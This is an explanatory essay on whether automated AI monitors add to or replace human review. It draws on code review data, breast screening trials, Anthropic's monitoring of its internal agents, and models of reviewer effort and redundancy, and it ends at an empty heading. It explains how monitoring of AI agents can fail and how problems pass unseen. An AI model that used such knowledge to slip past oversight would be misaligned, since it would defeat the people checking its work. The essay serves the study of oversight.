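# Does automated monitoring add to human review or replace it?

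## What counts as more oversight and what counts as replacement

Organisations that hand consequential work to software usually have people check some of it. Many now also run an AI monitor, an automated system that inspects work or behaviour and flags, blocks or comments on it. Software teams use these monitors to check code, screening clinics use them to check X-ray images, and AI companies use them to check the actions of their own AI systems. A monitor may increase the total amount of checking, or people may check less because it is there. Both can happen in the same organisation in the same month, so the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

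Suppose a software team uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands over many steps with little human input. The agent produces 1,000 changes a week, and 50 of them contain a real problem, such as a security hole. The team has time to read 100 changes a week, which it picks at random. Those 100 contain five of the problems on average, and the team catches four. The team then adds a monitor that inspects all 1,000 changes. It flags 30 of the 50 problems along with 19 harmless changes, and people read everything it flags, again catching four in five of the real problems. The numbers are only illustrative, but the effect of adding the monitor depends heavily on what the team does with its old reading and on what that reading was like.

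| Arrangement | Changes people read each week | Problems caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor; people read a tenth | 100 | 4 |
| Monitor; people read the flagged changes and 100 others | 149 | about 26 |
| Monitor; people read only the flagged changes | 49 | 24 |
| No monitor; people read everything with care | 1,000 | 40 |
| No monitor; people open everything but catch one problem in ten | 1,000 | 5 |

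If the team keeps up its random reading, the result is supplementation, in which the monitor adds checks while human checking stays the same or grows. If the team drops the random reading because it now has a monitor, the result is substitution, in which the monitor causes human checking to fall. People then read half as many changes as before, but the team catches six times as many problems. The gain comes from the 900 changes a week that nobody used to read. A team that had been reading all 1,000 with care would catch fewer problems after the same switch, 24 instead of 40.

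The random reading gives a team a way to find out what the monitor lets through, which it can't do by reading only flagged changes. It seems to add little else for the effort here, since it yields fewer than two extra catches a week. Even that figure assumes that the problems the monitor misses are no harder for people to spot than the rest, which may well be false.

### The measures

Coverage is the share of items that a person or machine inspects. Separate figures for human and machine coverage are useful because the monitor in the example raises overall coverage from 10% to 100%, while human coverage falls to 5% if people read only the flags. Depth is the time and attention that each inspected item receives. The detection rate is the share of real problems among inspected items that a checker catches, which is 60% for the monitor and 80% for the people. The false alarm rate is the share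 of harmless items that a checker flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Total oversight is the share of all real problems that people and machines together catch and act on. It rises from 8% to 48% when the team adds the monitor and reads only the flags. It is the hardest figure to obtain because its denominator includes the problems that nobody found.

Human reviewers have a detection rate, just as monitors do, but it is easy to overlook. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of the human review path as something to measure or state openly as an assumption.

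Human review, as used here, also requires authority, meaning that the person inspecting something can change or stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, and they stress that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts both watching and intervening as oversight of a running system, though the person who watches may hand the intervention to someone else. Someone who watches a dashboard but can neither halt anything nor call on anyone who can is not reviewing. Authority matters for monitors too, because a monitor that only leaves comments, which a developer can ignore, is a much weaker check than one that can block a change.

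The coverage and depth of human review can move in opposite directions. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review before merging) from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Where they detected no AI use in the writing, the share of merged pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author held at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their starting rate. Comments are a rough proxy for depth, since a reviewer can read closely and write nothing. But regular contributors were submitting far more code (the median increase was 183%), and it would be surprising if each line got the same attention.

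The gap between machine and human coverage can be even wider. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a monitor checks every action by agents on its most-used internal platform before the action runs. A separate monitor reviews transcripts afterward and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

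### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can have four roles in a review process. It can sort items before human review, so that people check only some of them or check some more closely than others. It can work in parallel as a second checker. It can check after the human has finished and send back anything the human may have missed. Or it can decide in the human's place, as Anthropic's monitor does when it blocks an agent's action. According to Mint, this happened about once in 47,000 decisions in August 2026.

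The parallel arrangement has two versions. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review of ways to fit AI into programmes where two radiologists read each image, distinguishes an AI that acts as an independent second reader from a "concurrent overlay", in which both radiologists see the software's marks during their own reading. An overlay can influence where radiologists look, for better or worse, but an independent reader can't unless they see its opinion before finishing their own reading.

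Breast screening also provides the clearest evidence that a tool's place in the process determines whether human work goes up or down. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed one AI tool in 17 different arrangements on the images of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. The existing check was already strong, with two people reading every image and arbitration on top. In the arrangement that the clinic ran live, the readers saw the tool's result only after reaching their own decision, and only if the tool recommended recalling a woman they had not recalled. That happened 1,345 times. Human arbiters looked again, usually for half a minute or less, and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom turned out to have cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check raised detection by about a tenth,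 while increasing the reading workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

de Vries and colleagues then simulated the same tool in the place of the second human reader, for the cases in which it agreed with the first reader that no recall was necessary. Human reads fell by 37%, and the simulated programme kept every cancer that routine reading had found. A more aggressive version, in which the tool also stood in for the second reader when both wanted a recall, cut workload by 44% and missed one cancer. Combining the late check with a replaced second reader gave 10.4% more cancers and up to 31% fewer human reads. This is total oversight rising while human checking falls, in a setting where careful review already existed.

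The study has not yet followed up on cancers that surface between screening rounds, so nobody knows how many cancers both the humans and the software missed. The savings come from simulations that use the readers' actual decisions and assume they would have made the same ones under the new arrangement. But a radiologist who knows that software will provide the only second opinion might read more or less carefully.

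### Attention, steps and staff

That last worry is that a reviewer may give each item less attention, which is the least visible of three ways monitoring can replace human review. A workflow may also drop a human step, or an organisation may cut staff or hours.

Lost attention leaves almost no trace. Automation complacency is the usual name for it when a person checks less because he or she relies on a machine to notice problems. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers who oversee coding agents assume that code is correct once it passes its automated tests. An approval that rests on this assumption looks the same in the records as an approval that follows an hour's reading. (People who face a long run of approval prompts also start to click through them by habit, monitor or no monitor.)

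A dropped step is easier to see because somebody has to change a rule. The simulated screening programme drops the second human reading for most women, and it is possible to identify exactly which ones. A software company can likewise decide that certain pull requests merge on an AI reviewer's approval alone. Whoever makes such a rule can at least estimate beforehand how many more problems will be missed, if earlier records show what the human step caught.

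Dropping review steps doesn't have to lead to staff cuts. A clinic with 37% fewer images to read can send its radiologists home early or have them spend the time on difficult cases. The danger is that a staff cut outlasts the circumstances that justified it. If the monitor later fails or the work changes, a department that has let its readers go can't return to careful reading the next week, as a team that had only been skimming could. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about AI companies, where automated research could motivate firms to employ fewer researchers and so leave fewer people to do oversight.

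### Compared with what?

Whether any of this counts as a loss depends on what would have happened without the monitor, and the evidence on that is hard to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from roughly 39% to 21%. The paper concludes that automated review replaced part of human review rather than only adding to it.

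"Replacement" does describe the change in shares, since people reviewed 89% of pull requests before the rollout and 68% after it. But the volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over the same period, so people reviewed more than twice as many as before, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Most of the added reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled, while the median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month. If the company had not bought AI reviewers, human coverage might have fallen just as far with nothing in its place, or management might have hired reviewers or slowed down. A single company's trend can't settle which. Late in the period, the company began to route some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and for those the word "replaced" is hard to dispute. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, which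 is somewhat reassuring, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

Review volume has grown outside that company too. Of the 239 people who answered the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. This growth makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret, because rising volume can be a cause or a result of adopting AI review. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume may push teams to adopt AI review, in which case it causes both the thinner human review and the adoption of the monitor, and neither of those causes the other. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found an effect in the opposite direction in open-source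 projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests and leaves the merge decision to a human maintainer. Submissions and maintainers' review workload both rose sharply after adoption. Submissions from people later fell, but the increase from automated accounts persisted. Holding volume constant in such a case removes part of the monitor's effect.

The quality of the earlier review matters as much as its quantity. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people wrote together with AI closed without any explicit review, so a monitor there would have had little human checking to replace. Nominal review, in which people sign off without really looking, is a more misleading baseline because it looks like complete human coverage on paper. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal whenever the volume of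 material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, if submitters can easily produce more and review capacity grows slowly. If a team with nominal review switches to reading only what a monitor flags, its records will show human review falling by 95%, but in the example at the start its catches would rise from 5 to 24. If a team of careful readers made the same switch, its records would show the same fall, but it would catch 16 fewer problems each week.

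### The oversight gap

One way to account for growth in the work is to track the oversight gap, which Chan and colleagues define as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They distinguish this from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, labour and tools available for oversight. An organisation can have plenty of capacity and leave it unused, to save money or through negligence. Chan and colleagues apply the idea to AI research and development, but it also applies fairly easily to a clinic or a software team.

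Automation could narrow the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight available, either by increasing oversight or by reducing the need for it. If AI systems do the routine work, people have more time to oversee. AI systems leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and they can be monitored continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Automated oversight tools may prove better or cheaper than human checkers. More capable systems might also make fewer errors and so need less oversight.

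Automation could also widen the gap. People who stop doing the work lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot mistakes in it, and mistakes made by AI may be harder to notice anyway. AI systems may be more error-prone than people, and they produce more output per week that needs review. Faster AI progress could also raise the stakes of each decision. Chan and colleagues note that researchers could spend the time automation frees on making AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

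If an agent's output grows, more problems can get through even when the monitor and the human reviewers both work as the team hoped. Suppose the agent in the opening example doubles its output to 2,000 changes a week, 100 of them with problems, and the team relies on the monitor. The monitor now flags 98 changes, so people read about as much as they did before it was introduced. The team catches 48 problems, which makes total oversight 48%, six times what it was. But 52 problems get through each week, up from 46.

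The number of problems caught is also an incomplete measure of oversight. For Chan and colleagues, overseeing a process means understanding it as well as exercising informed control over it, and a monitor can raise the catch rate without improving anyone's understanding of the work. To address this, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors question developers about their own projects, without AI help, and halt work that no responsible person can explain.

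Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their hours, including time spent reviewing AI output. They also propose re-examining samples of AI-generated work to record what kind of human review each piece had, how much AI assisted that review, and which defects were found and when. These records would let a company compare defect rates under careful human review, machine-assisted review and no review at all. They expect this measure to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

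## What models of double checking predict

A company that kept such records could work out whether its monitor helps from a few rates. Suppose people review every item and catch 80% of the problems on their own. The company then adds a monitor that catches 70%, and people still review every item but can now see the monitor's flags. Together they may catch more or less than 80%, depending on how people treat the problems the monitor flags and how many they still find among those it misses.

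Let a be the monitor's detection rate and c the share of its correct flags that people uphold. Let q be the share of the monitor's misses that people still catch. The combined detection rate is then

D = a·c + (1 − a)·q

This is only bookkeeping, since the monitor either flags a problem or misses it. If people alone caught a share h, the monitor raises detection only when

q > (h − a·c) / (1 − a)

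With h = 0.8, a = 0.7 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.33. People could lose more than half of their ability to find problems without help, and the company would still find as many problems as with human review alone. If they wrongly dismiss one correct flag in ten, so that c = 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.57. Dismissed flags have such a large effect here because the monitor flags more than twice as many problems as it misses.

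When a·c is larger than h, the threshold is negative, and the monitor helps even if people stop looking at anything it hasn't flagged. This condition holds for a team whose review was already nominal.

The formula treats h as fixed, but h may change over several years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that the EU's rules on human oversight largely assume a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability, although people's ability to overrule a machine can erode. Suppose a company switches its monitor off for a week to measure h and finds that people now catch 60%. A combined rate of 75% would then look like an improvement, even though the same people caught 80% before they had the monitor.

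### Problems that both checkers miss

People who catch 80% of all problems will probably catch a smaller share of the ones the monitor misses, because some problems are hard for people and monitors alike, such as a faint tumour or a security hole spread across several files. Suppose that people working alone catch 90% of the problems that the monitor would flag. Their overall rate of 80% then means that they catch only 57% of the problems it would miss. So q starts at 0.57, and the combined rate is at best 87%, when people work as hard as ever and uphold every correct flag. It would be 94% if they also caught 80% of the problems that the monitor misses.

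Shared blind spots can't make a monitor harmful by themselves. If people read as carefully as before and still act on every flagged problem they would have found anyway, D can't fall below h. But shared blind spots do reduce how far q can fall before the monitor does net harm. In the example, q can fall from 0.57 to 0.33, whereas it could fall from 0.80 to 0.33 if the two checkers' errors were unrelated.

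Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, centred their model of computer-assisted X-ray reading on this correlation, which most methods for assessing human reliability did not focus on. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied similar reasoning to computer security, where the value of an extra layer of defence also depends on how independent the layers are. Some of the dependence comes from how an organisation arranges the work. If the monitor and the reviewer both read only a coding agent's own summary of what it did, neither can catch a problem that the summary omits.

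Attention can lower q further. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, a review of errors made with computer aids, warns that the term "over-reliance" may be misleading, because several mechanisms can lead people to miss things when they use alerting systems, and training aimed at one may not affect the others. One possible mechanism is that even a diligent reviewer will sensibly want stronger signs of trouble before objecting to an unflagged item, because the absence of a flag is evidence that the item is harmless.

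An average over all cases can hide such an effect, since a rise in c and a fall in q may cancel out. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini used 50 professionals' readings of 180 mammograms, with and without computer support, to develop a method for detecting changes that common assessments may miss. Experiments are needed to measure how far human effort falls in practice.

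### Where to spend a thousand readings

Most teams can't read everything. Suppose a team receives 10,000 items a week, 100 of them harmful, and has time to read 1,000. If it picks items at random and catches 60% of the harmful ones it reads, it will see ten harmful items on average and catch six.

Adding a monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2% flags 80 harmful items and 198 harmless ones, 278 in all. Human reviewers who read these catch 48 harmful items and have time for 722 other readings. Only 20 of the 9,722 unflagged items are harmful, so the extra readings catch about one more. The table also shows the results if only 10 of the 10,000 items are harmful.

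| Weekly average | 100 harmful items | 10 harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by 1,000 random readings, without a monitor | 6 | 0.6 |
| Items that the monitor flags | 278 | 208 |
| Harmful items among the flags | 80 | 8 |
| Caught by reading the flags | 48 | 4.8 |
| Readings left over | 722 | 792 |
| Caught by spending them on unflagged items | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With 100 harmful items, reading a flagged item is about 140 times as likely to catch a harmful one as reading an unflagged item. A manager who counts catches per hour will therefore want to drop the leftover readings, which are spent on unflagged items. By that measure the manager is right, because the team would lose less than 2% of its catches.

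But the leftover readings are the team's only measure of what the monitor misses. Suppose the work changes and the monitor's detection rate drops from 80% to 40%. A team that reads only flagged items will see its weekly catches fall from 48 to 24, and it can't tell whether the monitor has got worse or the work has got safer. A team that kept up its leftover readings will see catches among unflagged items rise from 0.9 a week to 2.8, when safer work would have made them fall.

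The measure is slow, however. At 0.9 catches a week, the team will find nothing in about 40% of weeks. After ten weeks it can expect nine catches, which would give an estimate of about 20 missed items a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 38. To make this estimate, the team must also know that its readers catch 60% of the harmful items they see. It can't learn that from the sample, because nobody notices the harmful items that the readers overlook.

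If harmful items become ten times rarer and the monitor performs as well as before, about 25 of every 26 flags are false alarms, up from five in seven. Returning to five in seven would require a false alarm rate of 0.2%. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of the harmful items in the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on visual search in which people disproportionately missed rare targets. If reviewers caught only 30% of the harmful items in the queue, they would catch 2.4 a week, still four times as many as random reading achieved, so rarity is a weak reason to go back to random reading.

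The leftover readings now turn up one missed item about every ten weeks, though, which is a serious problem for measurement. Planting known problems in the work would give a faster answer, but only about problems that somebody thought to plant. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends periodic audits of this kind to detect a decline in human review.

The arithmetic assumes that every harmful item does equal damage and every reading takes equal time. It also leaves out shared blind spots, which would make the leftover readings even less productive.

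### Why a better monitor can weaken human effort

Reviewers may have good reasons of their own to slacken. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who has a worker and an AI system and wants to choose a good project from a set of unknown ones. The worker can put in effort e, which is burdensome, and learns what the projects are worth with probability e. The AI learns the same thing with probability E at no extra cost, and the worker knows E. The employer's and worker's interests differ somewhat. The worker's favourite project gives the employer a fraction α of the employer's best payoff, and the employer's favourite gives the worker a fraction β of the worker's best payoff, b. The employer first decides whether the worker or the AI has the final say, and the worker then decides how hard to work.

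If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI fails to find an answer, so the worker's benefit from extra effort is (1 − E)b. If the worker has the final say, effort also benefits the worker when the AI finds an answer, because the worker can choose a personal favourite over the AI's suggestion. The benefit rises to (1 − Eβ)b. People therefore work at least as hard when they have the final say. In both cases, effort falls as the AI improves, and Athey and colleagues describe the worker as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

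The model applies only loosely to the detection formula, because the worker is looking for a good option and a reviewer is looking for faults. In the simplest version, where the cost of effort rises with its square, effort under AI authority is proportional to 1 − E. Suppose q shrinks in the same way, from h to h(1 − a), and people uphold every correct flag. With h = 0.8 and a = 0.7, q falls to 0.24, below the threshold of 0.33, and people and monitor together catch 77% of problems, compared with 80% for people alone. A weaker monitor, with a detection rate of 40%, would lower the combined rate further, to 69%.

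Under this rule, the monitor helps only if its detection rate, a, is greater than 2 − 1/h, where h is the share of problems people catch alone. The monitor must therefore catch more than 75% of problems when people alone catch 80%, and more than 89% when they catch 90%. If people alone catch half of the problems or fewer, any monitor helps. Athey and colleagues derive the same expression with α in place of h. If the AI's reliability is below this threshold, an employer who gives it the final say may do better without it.

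In this model, an employer who needs human effort might deliberately use a less reliable AI than the technology allows ("unreliable AI"). Or the employer might leave the decision to the worker and use an AI biased toward options the worker dislikes ("antagonistic AI"), so that the worker tries harder to avoid having to accept its suggestion. This advice applies only when effort responds strongly to the AI's quality. A better AI is always worth having if effort responds weakly or if the worker's goals are far enough from the employer's.

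The result also depends on leaving out pay. Athey and colleagues look only at who should decide, and an employer who could observe careful reading and pay for it would have less need of these tricks. But according to *Flow-by-Flow*, Bastani and Cachon show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate. The sampling example suggests why. Without a monitor, a reader makes one catch in 167 random readings, so a bonus per catch has to cover the effort of 167 readings. If the reader sees only unflagged items, the bonus has to cover about 810. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists the remaining choices for a company unwilling to pay that much. It can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

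### More guards and less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about human guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned that the rush to post more of them at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001 could make the facilities less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages in which he describes three ways this could happen.

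A new component can fail in a way that makes the others fail too. Sagan's example is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy every other engine. If each engine has a small probability p of failing, a single-engine aircraft loses all power with probability p. The probability is about 0.8p with two engines and about 1.2p with three, so an aircraft with three engines is more dangerous than one with a single engine. For guards, the equivalent is a recruit who works for the attackers. A monitor could do similar harm if a reviewer drops a well-founded objection because the monitor rated the item safe.

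People may also do less because they expect others to make up for it, which Sagan calls "social shirking". Engineers' calculations tend to miss this because backup machine parts don't respond to one another's presence. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gives the numbers behind Sagan's illustration. In it, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, two guards are 84% effective together and three are about 83% effective. Five are 56% effective, which is worse than one, and six are useless.

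Even with these unfavorable numbers, the second guard is worth having, and adding a monitor to a single human reviewer is like adding a second guard. A monitor's performance also doesn't drop because a person is checking too. If the reviewer's effectiveness falls from 75% to 60%, a monitor with independent errors makes up for the loss if it catches at least 37.5% of problems. In Sagan's illustration, the harm comes from the guards added after the second, so it may be more relevant to a company that stacks several monitors and approvals.

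Bunn's main objection is that nobody outside the security agencies knew the real numbers. If each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points, the total climbs past 90% and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it reaches nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Effectiveness per guard could also rise at first. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force could also keep two people present wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe.

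Bunn proposed settling the matter with data from mock attacks, in which both sides carry non-lethal weapons. He cautioned that guards know when a test is under way and are probably less likely to shirk during it. Reviewers who know that an evaluation is running may also shirk less.

Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people offset a safety gain by taking more risk. He interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* this way. Four senior managers at the company that made its rocket boosters had supported postponing the launch because of unusually cold weather. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the main seal had a backup, but the cold had weakened both seals.

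An organisation with a monitor may be tempted to produce more. In the sampling example, the monitor cuts the number of harmful items that get through from 94 a week to 52 if people read only the flagged items. If the team then increases its output by 81%, the number goes back up to about 94.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument in which officials hire guards whenever security falls below the level they want. Traitors made the system backfire. Because the officials' ability to vet and control guards stayed constant as the force grew, infiltration increased. Security then dropped, and the officials hired even more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself but left the system more vulnerable to one. The simulation tests whether Sagan's mechanisms would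 produce the results he expected, but it gives no evidence of how strong they are in real organisations. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan identifies that article as Sagan's.

### Cheaper checks and more checking

Athey and colleagues' model and Sagan's shirking argument both concern how hard people work on a given task. An organisation also decides how much checking to do. A monitor reduces the number of human readings needed per catch, from 167 to about six in the sampling example. People usually want more of something useful when it takes less work to get, and this scale effect can increase the amount of human review.

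Suppose that catching a harmful item is worth the effort of 50 readings to the team. Without a monitor, review isn't worth doing, because a catch costs 167 readings. With one, the team should read all 278 flagged items and nothing else, so the monitor takes human review from zero to 278 items a week. But if a catch is worth 500 readings, the team should have been reading all 10,000 items before the monitor arrived. Afterward it should still read the flags, but a catch among unflagged items costs about 810 readings, so it should drop the rest. The same monitor, with the same decision rule, cuts human review by 97%. (If a catch is worth 1,000 readings, people should read everything in both cases.)

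The scale effect predicts that automated monitoring will add to human review where checking used to be too expensive, and replace it where checking was already worth the expense. This prediction assumes that the organisation weighs costs against benefits one item at a time and that the monitor costs almost nothing to run. It also leaves out the value of learning what the monitor misses. A team that counted this value would still have people read some unflagged items, even when the problems they caught would not alone justify the expense.

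Many organisations instead have a fixed budget or a fixed target. If the budget is fixed, the team keeps reading 1,000 items and only changes which ones. A team whose target is its old six catches a week could reach it by reading about 35 flagged items, then stop.

*READY or Not* sets a reliability target for an AI agent's work and looks for the oversight policy that meets it with the least effort. On a set of clinical audit questions, two agents were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's answers but only 29.6% of the second's. Since the agents were almost equally accurate, the difference came from how well the review policy could direct people to each agent's wrong answers. When the target is fixed, getting better at picking which answers to review reduces human review almost by definition.

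People could still have as much to read as before if the organisation applies the monitor to more work. At 278 flags per 10,000 items, the team's 1,000 weekly readings would cover the flags from about 36,000 items. If the additional 26,000 items had previously gone unchecked, the team would do the same amount of reading but look into problems it would otherwise never have seen. Upheld flags also create work after review, because the original team now has 48 problems a week to fix instead of six.

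### When volume outgrows the reviewers

As a monitor checks more work, it eventually flags more items than people can read. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need human review in a period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, people either leave some items unread or read each one less thoroughly, and the detection rate falls.

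The organisation may not notice that overloaded reviewers are missing more errors. If a share p of V items contain errors and reviewers detect a share d of them, the organisation sees V·p·d errors while V·p·(1 − d) get through. Suppose volume doubles from 1,000 items to 2,000, 5% of items contain errors, and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 40%. They catch 40 errors both before and after, so their record looks steady, but the number that get through rises from 10 to 60.

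Better AI output doesn't necessarily solve this. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites research on patent examiners as evidence that time pressure weakens review. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less valid on average.

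For the longer run, *Flow-by-Flow* assumes that the review load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, so load must eventually exceed capacity. Hiring and one-off cuts to the load only delay the date. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4. At that growth rate, the 278 flags in the sampling example would exceed the team's 1,000 weekly readings in just under five years, or in less than two if volume doubled every year. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), an earlier preprint by the same author, Hiroki Naito, also treats review as nominal once load exceeds capacity.

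The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on its premises. Naito calls the capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. He also assumes that a person must be accountable for every item, so he rejects using a second AI system as the checker, because somebody would have to verify that system too. If the organisation needs to know only how often the monitor fails, people can read far fewer items. The precision of a random sample depends on how many items people read and hardly at all on the total, so 722 readings give about as good an estimate of the rate of missed problems among 100,000 items as among 10,000. But the sample won't catch most of those problems, which matters a great deal if a single one can kill somebody.

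The argument also requires an open population of submitters whose output nobody controls, as with patent applications or court filings, and work that no mechanical check can prove correct. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because it doesn't meet the first condition. A software company's own coding agents don't fit the conditions very well either, because automated tests can verify some of their work and the company can run fewer agents when its reviewers fall behind.

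## Experiments on how people check when a machine also checks

Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people will try less hard as a machine gets better, but not by how much. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure this by giving people a machine that makes some mistakes, usually comparing them with a second group who do the same task without it. People in the second group check every item, so the machine can reduce careful checking but can't cover items that would otherwise go unchecked. The experiments are therefore informative about a reviewer's attention but nearly useless for estimating what a company gains when a monitor reads changes that nobody used to read.

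### Complacency, bias and loafing

Automation complacency causes harm when the machine fails to flag a problem and the reviewer, who has been checking less, misses it too. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, for instance by accepting a false mark on a scan. Aviation psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error, and some use "automation bias" for both.

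Social loafing is a drop in individual effort when people share a task instead of doing it alone, whether or not a machine is involved. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch write in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems to have little value, when their partner is good at it, and when their own work duplicates the partner's. Someone who double-checks the output of a reliable monitor could easily meet all four conditions.

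An experimenter can separate complacency from automation bias by choosing which mistakes the machine makes. If the machine leaves a real problem unmarked, the experiment measures omissions. If it gives a wrong answer that the available evidence contradicts, the experiment measures how often people go along with it. Both designs need people to judge the same items without the machine, because people also make mistakes unaided. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast images with a language model's risk estimates, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the model's wrong suggestion. Under that rule, a trainee who would have chosen the same wrong category without help also counts as biased.

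Social loafing is harder to isolate. An experiment could keep the machine's reliability fixed and vary whether anyone can see who missed a problem. Loafing should shrink when individual misses are visible, but so might complacency, because a reviewer who expects blame for a miss has a reason to look harder.

### Problems that the machine misses

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people use a basic flight simulator. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and others had no such aid. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the unaided group performed better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid, and the aided group's response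 rates were far lower than those of the volunteers who relied solely on flight instruments.

Cymek and colleagues used a more industrial task, asking 44 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. They analysed the results of 42. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the experimenters could record how much of each board a person uncovered and for how long. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The inspection was staged. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks of images but left out five of the 24 in the last block.

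People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. In the detection formula, q was about 66% for people working after the robot, compared with 85% for people working alone on the same defects. The evidence for a real difference is modest because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give roughly 0.07.

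The students who worked after the robot appeared to try as hard as the other group. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Both said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues had expected the robot's partners to search less. They suggest instead that these students looked without taking in what they saw. If so, a company that logs how long its reviewers spend on each item, or how far they scroll, could miss the loss entirely.

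Cymek and colleagues frame this as a study of social loafing, but complacency explains the result equally well, since the students had just watched the robot find all 72 defects. The study had no group with a human partner. They describe an earlier experiment, by Cymek and Manzey (2022), that did pair people with people. When the first of two quality checkers was almost error-free, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone. So the effect may not require a machine, and a human second reader isn't a safe baseline either.

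The robot's partners found fewer of the defects it missed than people working alone did, but each team probably found more defects overall. In the last block, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects, and its partners found an average of 3.3 of the other 5. If they left the robot's marks in place, the teams caught about 93% of defects in that block. People working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment. The formula predicts this advantage because the robot detected 95% of defects over the four blocks, so it would beat unaided people even if its partners stopped looking. An inspector who cares about total oversight should still want the robot, although the additional human check adds less than it seems to.

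### Wrong advice

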